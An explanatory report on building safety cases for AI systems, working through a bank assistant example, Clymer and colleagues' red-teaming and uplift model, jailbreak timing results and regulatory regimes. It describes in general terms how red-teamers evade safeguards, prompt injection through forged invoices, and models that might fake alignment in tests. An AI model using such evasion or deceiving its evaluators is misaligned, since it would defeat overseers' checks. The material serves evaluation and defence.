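Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram, because readers of a long report can struggle to see which evidence supports which claim. Bishop and Bloomfield set out the ideas behind one notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), in *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (1998). Kelly gave the standard account of the other, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in *Arguing Safety* (1998), a doctoral thesis at the University of York. The two have much the same parts under different names:

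| CAE | GSN | Example from the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal | Attacks will cost no more than $150,000 a year |
| Argument | Strategy | Multiply attacks per year, success rate and average loss |
| Evidence | Solution | The log of the 200 attacks on the new assistant |
| Usually part of the claim or argument | Context | Personal customers only, with a limit on each payment |
| Usually part of the claim or argument | Assumption | The supplier announces every model update |

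GSN has separate symbols for context and assumptions, which makes them harder to overlook. It is also well established. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN. But using either notation doesn't ensure that the reasoning is sound, and a bad argument can look convincing in a tidy diagram.

Feakins and colleagues drew a GSN case for an advanced AI system. Its top goal is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below that are two hazardous events: the model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or it only pretends to share its developers' aims. For each, the case covers what the developer did during development, at deployment and afterwards, which makes it broader than a case built only on tests before release. However, the top goal contains no threshold, so the diagram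 cannot show how much remaining risk would be acceptable.

### A small case for the bank

The bank's argument could use a simple calculation:

expected yearly loss = attacks per year × share that succeed × average loss per success

With 2,000 attacks a year, a 5% success rate and an average loss of $1,000, the expected loss is $100,000, which is below the limit. To rely on that figure, the bank needs to support at least seven sub-claims:

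| Sub-claim | Evidence that could support it | Does the before-and-after test support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The bank has identified the ways an attack could cause a serious loss | Threat modelling, records of past fraud | No |
| Attackers will make no more than 2,000 attempts a year | Fraud records, monitoring | No |
| About 5% of the testers' attacks succeed with the defence in place | Attack log, ledger | Yes |
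| Real attackers will do no better than the testers | Tests with skilled, adaptive attackers and wide coverage | No |
| A successful attack will cost $1,000 on average | Payment limits, records of recovered money | No |
| Customers use the same model, settings and defence that the bank tested | Release records | No |
| Staff will notice and stop a new kind of attack | Drills, alarm records | No |

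Even the supported sub-claim is uncertain. With 10 successes in 200 attacks, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is 2.7% to 9.0%. At 9%, the expected loss would be $180,000, so the bank's test does not rule out a breach of its limit. If 5% of attacks kept succeeding, the bank would need to run about 430 attacks in total to bring the upper end of the interval below 7.5%, the highest success rate the limit allows.

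The calculation does not use the 24 successes from the first round. Whether the loss is tolerable depends on how often attacks succeed now, so the 58% reduction in the press release does not support the top claim.

The first round of testing becomes useful if the bank has to show that it has reduced the risk far enough. Feakins and colleagues describe a British principle under which companies must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". A company may stop only when the cost of a further measure would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. At the 12% success rate found in the first round, the expected loss would have been $240,000 a year, so the defence saves about $140,000 a year. The bank can compare that saving with the defence's cost, and do the same for each further measure. Under this principle, meeting the $150,000 limit would not excuse the bank from adding a cheap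 measure that prevented most of the remaining fraud.

### Measuring how long safeguards delay an attacker

Clymer and colleagues give the fullest published example of a safety case for misuse. In their example, an imaginary developer has an AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. Because the assistant has this ability, the developer has to argue that its safeguards make misuse too slow and difficult. The safeguards are refusal training, identity checks, classifiers on inputs and outputs, account bans, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and daily updates that fix known weaknesses.

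Specialists in the threat first write a set of harmful requests. These should cover each stage of the harmful project in the proportions that a malicious user would need. The specialists don't show the requests to the people who build the safeguards. If the real requests would be too dangerous to show to testers, the developer can substitute safer ones, but it must show that the safeguards respond to both kinds in the same way.

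Red-teamers then try to get the requests answered. They may reword a request, split it up, combine parts of several answers, and take the requests in any order. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means the answer is as helpful as one from a version without safeguards. Each red-teamer's results are plotted as a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent evading safeguards.

Such a curve contains information that an attack success rate leaves out. One red-teamer might fulfil a new request every two hours for a week. Another might fulfil none for four days, then find a universal jailbreak and fulfil the whole list in an afternoon. Their totals would be the same, but other people could copy the second red-teamer's jailbreak and use it immediately.

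Clymer and colleagues measure some safeguards separately from the main red-teaming test. If the system kept banning red-teamers, they would spend much of their time opening accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the system therefore tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their score. A different team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that testers cannot use. If each new account takes eight hours and a red-teamer would have lost three accounts, the developer adds 24 hours to that person's curve. Attackers may get faster with practice, so the developer should time the tenth account as well as the first.

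Daily updates create a different problem. A real user might need only a few answers a day, so an update could fix a jailbreak before the user had benefited much from it, but a red-teamer who found the same jailbreak could finish the whole list of requests before the next update. The test therefore applies updates every 24 hours or after three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first. If jailbreaks are too rare to test the updates properly, the developer can make variations of one that worked, give them to several red-teamers and measure how quickly the updates stop them.

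The developer finally combines the curves and extends them beyond the time tested. Extending them needs caution because a defence can hold for hundreds of rounds and then fail suddenly, as Deep and colleagues found with their attacks on hidden secrets.

### From hours to expected harm

The curves show how much time safeguards cost an attacker. To work out how much harm that prevents, Clymer and colleagues use an uplift model, which estimates how much the assistant adds to existing risk. Its main formula is:

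expected harm per year = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the average damage from a successful one. The function *p*(*t*) is the chance that someone who spends time *t* will succeed, and *f*(*t*) is the distribution of time that attackers are willing to spend. The integral averages the chance of success over all attackers. The developer calculates the expected harm with no assistant, with an unguarded assistant and with the guarded one. The uplift is the expected harm with the guarded assistant minus the expected harm with no assistant.

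Safeguards enter the model by stretching the time scale. Suppose an attacker makes *Q* requests per week to an unguarded assistant, so *r* requests take *r*/*Q* weeks. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes a further *E*(*r*) weeks, then:

*p* guarded (*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p* unguarded (*r*/*Q*)

For example, an attacker who makes ten requests a week takes ten weeks to make 100. If evasion adds another ten weeks, the attacker needs twenty weeks to reach the same chance of success. The effect on risk depends on how many attackers would keep going that long.

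These figures are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose 100 people a year attempt to cause a serious harm, and each has a 2% chance of success after ten weeks with an unguarded assistant. The expected number of harms is 100 × 2% = 2 a year. If the extra effort deters three quarters of these people, 25 still try and the expected number falls to 0.5 a year.

This assumes that the other 75 give up. If they continue without the assistant and each has a 0.4% chance of success, they add 0.3 harms, for a total of 0.8. If nobody had the assistant, all 100 would face that 0.4% chance, giving 0.4 harms. The guarded assistant therefore adds 0.4 harms a year.

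With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant's contribution would be acceptable but the total would not. Clymer and colleagues word their top claim in two ways, saying that the assistant does not "pose" risk above the threshold and that it does not "increase" risk above it. Their model measures the increase, so a developer who uses it should use the second wording.

The model makes six explicit assumptions. Clymer and colleagues accept that some are false but argue that developers can compensate by choosing cautious values. For example, the model treats attempts as independent, although one person's jailbreak can help everyone else. It also fixes the number of attempts, although a helpful assistant might tempt more people to try. It further assumes that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes.

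### The claim tree from C0 to C3

Clymer and colleagues assemble the evidence into a tree in which lower claims support the ones above them. Their numbering has no C2.2.1.1.

| Claim | What the developer has to show | Support offered |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The assistant does not raise the risk above the threshold | C1, C2 and C3 |
| C1 | It could do so only by helping novices along one known pathway | Experts' assessment of capability tests |
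| C2 | Risk along that pathway stays below the threshold | C2.1, C2.2 and C2.3 |
| C2.1 | The developer will correct rising risk within a month | Written policies |
| C2.2 | The evaluations do not understate risk over the next month | The seven claims below |
| C2.2.1.2 | The requests represent what attackers would ask | Expert assessment |
| C2.2.1.3 | The tested safeguards are no stronger than the real ones | Nearly identical design, expert assessment |
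| C2.2.1.4 | Red-teamers are abler than novices on average, and have the resources and incentives to succeed | Credentials, pay, access to information |
| C2.2.1.5 | The model behaves in tests as it does in use | Reasons for thinking that deception or tampering is unlikely |
| C2.2.2 | The estimated delay from account bans is not too high | Separate red team, expert assessment |
| C2.2.3 | The uplift model does not understate current risk | Expert assessment |
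| C2.2.4 | Nor does it understate risk if the safeguards suddenly fail | Expert assessment of a simulation |
| C2.3 | The forecast risk is below the threshold | The definition of the threshold |
| C3 | The safeguards will stay in place or improve | Commitments, lack of outsiders likely to remove them |

C2.3 has the kind of gap that Feakins and colleagues criticise. It relies on a definition, which cannot show that forecast risk is below the threshold. The developer has to give the uplift model's actual result there, with its margin of error.

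The tree also makes it easier to see how doubts accumulate. Eleven of its claims have nothing below them. If a reviewer were 95% sure of each, and any errors were independent, the chance that all eleven were true would be only 57%. C0 could still be true if one of them failed, because cautious estimates elsewhere might make up for it. But a reviewer who finds every step plausible should not conclude that the whole argument is nearly certain.

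The argument depends on C1 because the rest of the tree considers only novices, not experts or wealthy groups. If the assistant would also help a well-funded team, C1 is false, and the red-team results cannot make up for that.

### Are the red-teamers as able as the attackers?

The developer in the example hires red-teamers with a record of evading safeguards, pays them well for success and gives them at least as much information as attackers would have. The red-teamers own no shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer the product to pass. These are good precautions, but they support a claim about the average red-teamer, whereas whether a jailbreak is found and shared depends on the luckiest or most skilled attacker.

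Suppose each of 20 red-teamers has a 2% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, and each of 500 less able attackers has a 0.5% chance. The red team would have a 33% chance of finding one, and the attackers together would have a 92% chance. Clymer and colleagues recognise that the pool of attackers grows after release, so their red team keeps working and searches social media and black markets for jailbreaks. The developer therefore relies on that continuing search as well as on the test before release.

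In later tests, the time needed to find a jailbreak varied widely. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. The institute's experts took about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one and more than 7 hours on the other, roughly a 40-fold increase. But seven hours would add less than 2% to a novice's project that would take ten weeks of full-time work. Even a 40-fold improvement can be too small to deter anyone, so it is useful that the uplift model compares the delay with the length of the whole project.

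Much longer delays would matter more. Cunningham and colleagues' testers spent 1,736 hours on Anthropic's final classifier system without finding a full universal jailbreak, which is more than four times the length of the ten-week project. But those were hours of human work, and Anthropic's automated red-teaming system has since done at least as well as the best bounty-programme entries within two days. If novices can get similar programs, a curve based on people working by hand will greatly overstate the delay.

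### Does a jailbroken model lose some of its ability?

An attacker may get past the safeguards and still receive a poor answer. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems. They then used jailbreaks to overcome the refusals and checked the answers. Some jailbreaks cut accuracy by as much as 92%, while others reduced it very little.

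Clymer and colleagues allow for weaker answers by scoring each one against the answer from an unguarded model. This is better than counting every non-refusal as a success, but a grader who looks mainly for detail could give a high score to instructions that are detailed and wrong. The developer would then overestimate the risk, which is at least safer than underestimating it.

Developers should not assume that jailbreaks always make a model less useful. *The Jailbreak Tax* tested mainly Llama models from 2024, and the loss of ability depended heavily on the jailbreak method. An attacker who can compare methods will choose one that preserves the model's ability. Clymer and colleagues therefore assume, in their simulation of a sudden failure, that an assistant whose safeguards have failed is as useful as one that never had any.

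### Do the requests and test conditions match real use?

A representative set of requests is easiest to write when there is one well-understood route to harm. If there are many, the specialists may leave some out. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing a task that is unusually easy to disguise as legitimate work, reasoning that if red-teamers cannot get help with it, attackers will probably fail with tasks that are harder to disguise. The developer would need evidence for this, because a safeguard can be strong in one area of harm and weak in another, as FAR.AI's tests showed.

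Some features of the test make the safeguards look weaker than they are. Red-teamers can start with the easiest requests, although a real project might need the hard ones first. They also learn each answer's score, as participants in Anthropic's public challenge did. The developer could remove these advantages to get a more realistic estimate, but would then need better evidence about how attackers work.

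The claim that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use depends on judgements that can go out of date. For example, Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that language models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. A developer would need to check that this still holds before relying on it in a safety case for a newer model.

Their approach suits harms that require many requests over days or weeks. They say it would be difficult to apply where a few requests are enough to cause harm, and they leave open how to handle harms that happen too quickly for the developer to respond. The bank's assistant is closer to these cases, since one hidden instruction in an invoice could trigger a payment within seconds. The bank can still estimate yearly losses, but it should rely more on payment limits and customer confirmation than on attackers giving up.

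### How much of the answer comes from expert guesses?

Expert judgement appears at seven points in the tree. It is the only evidence listed for three of the eleven lowest claims (C2.2.1.2, C2.2.3 and C2.2.4). Experts have to estimate how many people will make an attempt, how long they will persist, how likely they are to succeed without AI and how much damage a successful attempt would do. They have few past cases to learn from when the catastrophe is rare.

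In the invented example, such errors multiply quickly. The estimate of 0.5 harms a year comes from multiplying 100 attempts by a 2% chance of success and the 25% of attackers who persist. If the number of attempts and the chance of success could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the share persisting by a factor of two, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 9 harms a year. With a threshold of one harm a year, the developer could not say whether the assistant was safe enough, however carefully it had measured the safeguards.

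A claim about the reduction in risk depends less on these guesses. If there were 1,000 attempts instead of 100, the expected harms would fall from 20 to 5 instead of from 2 to 0.5. The reduction is 75% in both cases, because the number of attempts changes both figures by the same factor. A developer can therefore be fairly confident that its safeguards remove most of the added risk but very uncertain whether the remainder is acceptable. Both claims still depend on the share of attackers who persist, which red-teaming cannot measure.

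Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They think it is generally better than no model and that cautious estimates can account for some of the uncertainty, but they warn that too much caution would cause false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. A reasonable compromise is to publish the range of results under different experts' estimates, along with the assumption that affects the results most. If that range crosses the threshold, the developer should add another safeguard or gather better evidence instead of relying on the expert whose estimate is most convenient.

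The AI Security Institute presents the example as one of several approaches. A developer might instead show that the model lacks the dangerous ability, or help make society more resilient, for instance by securing the infrastructure that attackers would target.

### Do companies publish anything like this?

Critics say that real company reports fall well short of the worked examples. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 post on the AI Lab Watch blog, reviews what four companies said about models that might help people make biological weapons. It says that OpenAI and especially Anthropic gave a reasonable outline of their safeguards and decent evidence that these were robust, but that neither made a full and valid safety case. Google DeepMind had published almost nothing about how its safeguards worked.

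The post's criticism of xAI shows the value of looking for defeaters. xAI had reported that its model answered 0% of harmful requests by default and 1% with a jailbreak. The post points out that the model did not refuse direct requests about making a nerve agent. It also notes that xAI could reply that the safeguards are deliberately narrow and effective within their limits. A proper safety case would have stated those limits, so readers could tell whether the nerve agent example contradicted the claim.

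*AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* discusses a much stricter standard, a structured, auditable argument that an AI system is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. It suggests that a company might have to keep its total risk over its lifetime below 0.25%. No set of attack tests could establish such a figure by itself. That is a strong objection to promising near-certainty that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe, but it applies less to a bank that wants to limit fraud losses and can compare its forecasts with actual losses.

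In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" that the company was building towards. It acknowledged that each new level of AI capability brings complexity that makes them hard to produce with the rigour expected in aviation or nuclear power. The company still argued that developers should be required to have structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run, the trial-and-error stage of training, on the most advanced models. An incomplete safety case can be useful for this purpose if its authors mark what is missing.

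### Is safety a property of the model or of its setting?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that AI safety is not a property of a model, because the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. For example, a bank's assistant that can only read a customer's messages cannot send money to a fraudster, whatever the fraudster writes. The bank could not use a general safety case for the model to decide whether to give the assistant access to payments.

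*AI safety is sometimes a model property* replies that some measures make sense in the model itself, while others belong in the system around it or the setting where people use it. Training a model to refuse requests for weapons can help in every product that uses the model. The bank's rule about confirming new payees has to be part of the bank's system.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes the two approaches as downstream and upstream. Traditional safety engineers work downstream, on a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on particular roads at particular speeds. Researchers who study the most advanced AI tend to work upstream, on whether a model could escape human control or explain how to make a bomb.

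The bank needs both, and has to check that they apply to the same conditions. Its supplier might provide a case, based on tests through an ordinary chat window, that the model refuses requests about weapons. This would not support a claim about instructions hidden in invoices. A supplier's test of prompt injections would be relevant only if it used tools, permissions and documents similar to the bank's. The bank should copy the supplier's stated conditions into the context of its own case, and treat every difference from its own conditions as a possible defeater.

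### Can developers judge their own systems?

The people who write a safety case usually want the system released. Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, warned in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that asking someone to argue that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that rubber-stamp a decision. They also report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

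Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case requires developers to collect evidence about risks from the start. Developers would first list the hazards, then keep a log of what they did about each one. This makes it harder to choose the evidence after choosing the conclusion, but the people who compile the list still decide which hazards to include.

OpenAI's 2026 guidelines try to make disagreement part of the safety review. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜淑情, another team member must look for weaknesses in the safety case and write a dissenting report with an independent estimate of risk. The team that runs the training has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies can see the documents, and auditors should get enough access to check them.

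These rules address confirmation bias directly, and the dissenting report is a practical way to find defeaters. But the dissenter and the leaders all work for the company, and someone with a veto may hesitate to use it when a delay would be expensive. Outside auditors are a stronger check if they can choose their own tests and publish what they find.

In an earlier paper (2024), Clymer and other colleagues suggested that reviewers should also consider a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that safety authorities, including Britain's Ministry of Defence, have considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. That history is a reason for caution about the name and format, but a second team with the opposite task could still be useful, and whoever writes OpenAI's dissenting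 report has much the same job. The bank could ask a few of its fraud investigators to write the strongest honest argument against release, and pay them the same whether or not the assistant goes live.

### Comparing risks when nobody knows the right answer

For some tasks, evaluators have no ground truth, or agreed set of correct answers. In January 2026, Lee and colleagues, who reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and structured arguments, proposed a reusable argument for such tasks. The developer compares the AI system with an existing system and argues that the AI system adds no unacceptable risk. Their main case study is an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government, a task in which experts can reasonably disagree about the best bid.

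The bank's ledger shows where money went, but perhaps nobody can say how often a careful person *should* detect an excellent forgery, so the bank could compare the assistant with the staff who currently handle invoices. Suppose it gives the staff and the assistant matched sets of 200 forged invoices each, mixed with genuine ones, and the staff pay 16 of the forgeries while the assistant pays 10. The assistant's rate of paying forgeries is 3 percentage points lower, with a 95% interval from 7.8 points lower to 1.8 points higher. If the bank had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 2 points, it could claim that the assistant's rate exceeds the staff's by no more than that margin.

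Even if the assistant and human employees have the same error rate, their risks may differ. Employees may fall for different forgeries, and one may ask a colleague about a strange invoice, whereas every copy of the assistant may make the same mistake. A fraudster who finds a forgery that works could therefore send it to thousands of customers in one night. The comparison should include the largest plausible loss as well as the average error rate.

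The argument also depends on the baseline against which risk is measured. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, 2025) consider it generally sensible for AI companies to measure how much risk their models add to what would exist without them. They found that some companies had recently begun to use competitors' models as the baseline. According to the AI Lab Watch post, OpenAI's 2025 policy allowed it to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

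These conditions matter because a moving baseline can hide a large increase in risk. If each of ten companies in turn released a model 10% riskier than the last, every company could say it had added only a little risk, but the tenth model would be about 2.6 times as risky as the original baseline. A developer that makes a comparative argument should therefore also compare its system with a fixed baseline, such as the risk before any of these models existed, and set an upper limit that does not rise when a competitor becomes less careful.

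## What do regulators and official guidance ask for?

Several laws oblige companies to test how their systems withstand attack, but none of the main regimes clearly requires them to attack an undefended version for comparison. Regimes can be compared by whether they require adversarial testing, whether they require an undefended baseline, who must run the tests, and whether they set a numerical pass mark. They also differ in whether they are law, which authorities can enforce, or guidance, which companies may decline to follow.

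| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Adversarial testing? | Undefended baseline? | Who tests? | Numerical pass mark? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, not yet applicable | Implied | No | Provider | Provider chooses |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Law, applicable | Yes | No | Developer or outsiders | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Yes | Partly | Developer and, usually, outsiders | Developer chooses |
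| EU financial resilience law (DORA) | Law, applicable | Yes | No | Independent testers | No |
| US medical-device rules | Law, with voluntary guidance | In the guidance | No | Manufacturer or outsiders | No |
| UK nuclear site licence | Law, with guidance for inspectors | Not for the safety case | No | Operator | Risk targets in the guidance |
| UK safeguard principles | Voluntary | Yes | Not among the five steps | Developer, ideally with outsiders | Developer chooses |
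| US NIST guidance | Voluntary | Yes | No | Anyone | No |

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include those used in employment, education, law enforcement and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires these systems to resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. It mentions deceptive inputs and tampering with training data but does not expressly require providers to test their systems by attacking them. Defences need only be "appropriate" to the circumstances and the risks.

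Article 9 of the Act also requires providers to test high-risk systems before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. Providers must therefore set numerical thresholds, but they can choose the values. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage common benchmarks and measurement methods, which could eventually make those values comparable. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) identifies shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55 and offers its analysis to the people writing the standards.

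These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed that date to 2 December 2027. For systems that are high-risk because they form part of a regulated product, the regulation moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to its preamble, the postponements were due to delays in writing standards and setting up national authorities. The regulation also confirms that a high-risk system that meets the cybersecurity requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting those of Article 15.

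The same regulation created a rule that comes closer to requiring proof that a defence works. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned certain systems that can produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. If a system has another purpose, the ban applies only where such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably. The preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding, treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output. Providers must account for foreseeable ways around the safeguards.

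To demonstrate a reduction, a provider would need some idea of how often the system produced the material without the safeguards, but the regulation does not require that measurement. A provider could instead try to show that the remaining rate is very low. The regulation also does not specify how large a reduction is enough, so regulators and courts will have to decide.

### The most capable general-purpose models

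*Article 55* of the AI Act requires adversarial testing of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission will begin enforcing it on 2 August 2026, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers must document their tests, but *Recital 114* in the Act's preamble lets them choose between internal and independent external testing.

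Developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can show compliance by following the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). The Code is voluntary, but developers who don't follow it must satisfy the Commission in another way.

The Code comes closer than the other regimes to requiring a before-and-after comparison. Before release, a developer sends the EU's AI Office a report that compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model "fully elicited", meaning testers have drawn out as much of its ability as they can. This resembles the reporting Bowen and colleagues proposed. But the report compares estimates of risk, which may be as rough as "moderate" and "critical", and developers need not run the same attacks in both conditions.

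The more a developer's decision to release a model relies on safeguards, the more thoroughly it must test them. If the model would be harmless without safeguards, light testing may be enough. Otherwise, the developer has to examine whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got around them, and how likely they are to become more or less effective.

The Code lets developers define acceptable risk, but they must justify their criteria and add a safety margin that accounts for the possibility that attackers will defeat the safeguards. They must also describe foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold, which amounts to listing some of the defeaters in advance.

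The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five are too few to check an automated judge. If the judge got 10% of responses wrong, there would be a 59% chance that none of its mistakes appeared in the sample. The AI Office can ask for more, and should when a developer's argument relies heavily on automated scoring.

### Banks, medical devices and nuclear sites

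The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. Firms chosen by their supervisors must undergo threat-led penetration testing, usually at least every three years. In these tests, skilled testers attack the firm's live systems, imitating the criminals or hostile states most likely to target it.

A specialist first studies who might attack the firm and how. A red team then attacks for at least 12 weeks without telling the staff who defend the systems. Afterwards, the attackers and defenders review the attack together, and the firm plans its repairs. Banks under the European Central Bank's direct supervision must hire external testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the supervisor approves, but must hire external testers for every third test.

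This test imitates a determined fraudster much better than replaying a fixed list of attacks does. It has no undefended baseline, because it tests whether attackers can defeat the firm's defences as a whole. The firm receives an attestation that the test followed the rules, not that its systems are secure. A 12-week campaign is close to a single trial in Kaur's sense, so one campaign in which the attackers fail cannot establish that the rate of successful attacks is low.

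In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet, such as many insulin pumps. Manufacturers must have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and a plan for dealing with weaknesses found after release. The statute does not mention penetration testing, but guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends it, along with tests showing that each defence controls the threat it was meant for. The FDA wants test reports to describe the testers' independence and expertise, and the tests' scope, length and methods. A manufacturer may use another approach, but must still persuade the FDA before selling the device.

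British nuclear operators need a safety case by law. Condition 14 of the standard site licence requires them to have adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases at every stage from design to decommissioning. The condition does not require adversarial testing, and separate security regulations deal with sabotage.

The nuclear regulator's guidance to its inspectors contains numerical targets. For someone outside the site, the yearly risk of death from accidents there should not exceed one in 10,000, and the objective is one in a million. Operators must still reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The targets apply to the total risk from accidents at a site, so no single test can show that an operator has met them. Operators can estimate part of that risk from long records of how pumps, valves and other components fail. AI developers have much less evidence about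 how often attackers will try something and succeed.

### Voluntary guidance in Britain and the United States

The UK AI Security Institute has no power to approve or block AI models. AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* nevertheless gives developers a more complete plan for testing a defence than most of the laws do. It has five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, including the outcomes they should prevent and the attackers they should stop.
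2. Describe the safeguards and how they are meant to meet those requirements.
3. Collect and document evidence that they do.
4. Plan how to reassess them after release.
5. Justify whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

The first step matters most for the bank. If the bank had started by requiring that fraudsters with ordinary accounts be unable to trigger payments through invoices, it would have noticed that typed attacks could not test this requirement. The last step stops a developer from treating test results alone as a conclusion. UK AISI presents the principles as recommended best practice and supplies a template for applying them. It lets developers decide how much protection to require, so two companies could follow all five steps and accept very different risks.

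Guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, is also voluntary. Its *Generative AI Profile* (2024) suggests red-teaming to assess how well a system resists prompt injection and other attacks. *NIST AI 800-2*, first released as a draft in January 2026, covers automated benchmark tests of language models, from choosing a benchmark to reporting the results. It would help the bank run a fixed set of attacks well, but the bank would still need a separate test with attackers who adapt.

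Congress has not yet passed a law regulating the most advanced AI models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before an advanced model is released. Another, the SAFE AI Act (still a discussion draft), would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

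### Penetration testing when the same attack does not always work

*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) proposes that testers report the number of trials, the success rate and the exact configuration, including the model version, the prompts, the documents the system retrieved and the tools it could use. Testers can usually repeat a successful attack on a traditional server, but an attack on an AI assistant might work three times in twenty, and a small change to the assistant's settings might stop it altogether.

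Allahbakhsh and colleagues also propose a different definition of a successful attack. They count an attack as penetration if an attacker with the stated abilities can make the AI violate one of the system's objectives. A forged invoice that makes a bank's assistant pay a stranger can therefore count, even if the fraudster hasn't stolen a password or broken into a computer. The objective has to be specific enough to test, such as "The assistant must not pay a new payee without the customer's confirmation" rather than "the assistant should be safe".

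Their proposal has five possible outcomes, which would look like this for the bank:

- **Confirmed penetration:** a forged invoice repeatedly triggers payments.
- **Conditional penetration:** the invoice works only if the customer has switched off payment confirmations.
- **Behavioural susceptibility:** the invoice distorts the assistant's summary but does not cause a payment.
- **Non-security failure:** the assistant pays the wrong supplier although nobody attacked it.
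- **No observed penetration:** none of the tested scenarios violated an objective.

The middle category records near misses that an attack success rate would count as failed attacks. A distorted summary may not cost the customer anything today, but it shows that the invoice can influence the assistant, which could become dangerous if the bank gave the assistant more tools. Allahbakhsh and colleagues stress that the final outcome applies only to the tested scenarios and does not show that the system is secure in general.

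They do not set a minimum number of trials, but say the number should depend on how variable the system is and how serious a violation would be. The number matters when checking a repair. Suppose an attack worked in 3 of 20 trials, or 15%. If the bank changed nothing and tried the attack once more, the attack would fail 85% of the time, so one failed attempt is hardly any evidence of a repair. The bank would need 19 failed attempts in a row to reject a 15% success rate at the usual 5% significance level. Because 20 trials give only a rough estimate, the original rate could have been as low as about 5%, and the bank would then need 59 failed attempts in a row.

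### What evaluators should disclose

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* sets out recommendations from an international network of government AI institutes. ISED is Canada's innovation and industry department. The recommendations are voluntary. At a minimum, evaluators should disclose:

- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it represents;
- what they measured and how;
- the system they tested and its settings;
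- the uncertainty and other limits of the results;
- any conflict of interest.

If a language model acted as the judge, ISED wants evaluators to report which model it was, what instructions it had and how far people checked its decisions. The network also wants almost every evaluation to include confidence intervals. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%.

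ISED suggests that when two models' intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to think one is better, but this is not a firm rule. The Wilson intervals for the bank's two success rates, about 8.2% to 17.2% and 2.7% to 9.0%, overlap slightly, yet the interval for the difference between the rates excludes zero. A report on a before-and-after test should therefore give an interval for the change as well as one for each version.

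The network advises evaluators to withhold from publication dangerous test material, details that would help attackers, and enough of the test questions to stop developers from training on them. Evaluators can give different readers different amounts of detail. The bank could publish its counts and methods, show its supervisor the forged invoices in confidence, and give its model supplier the attacks that worked so the supplier can fix the weakness.

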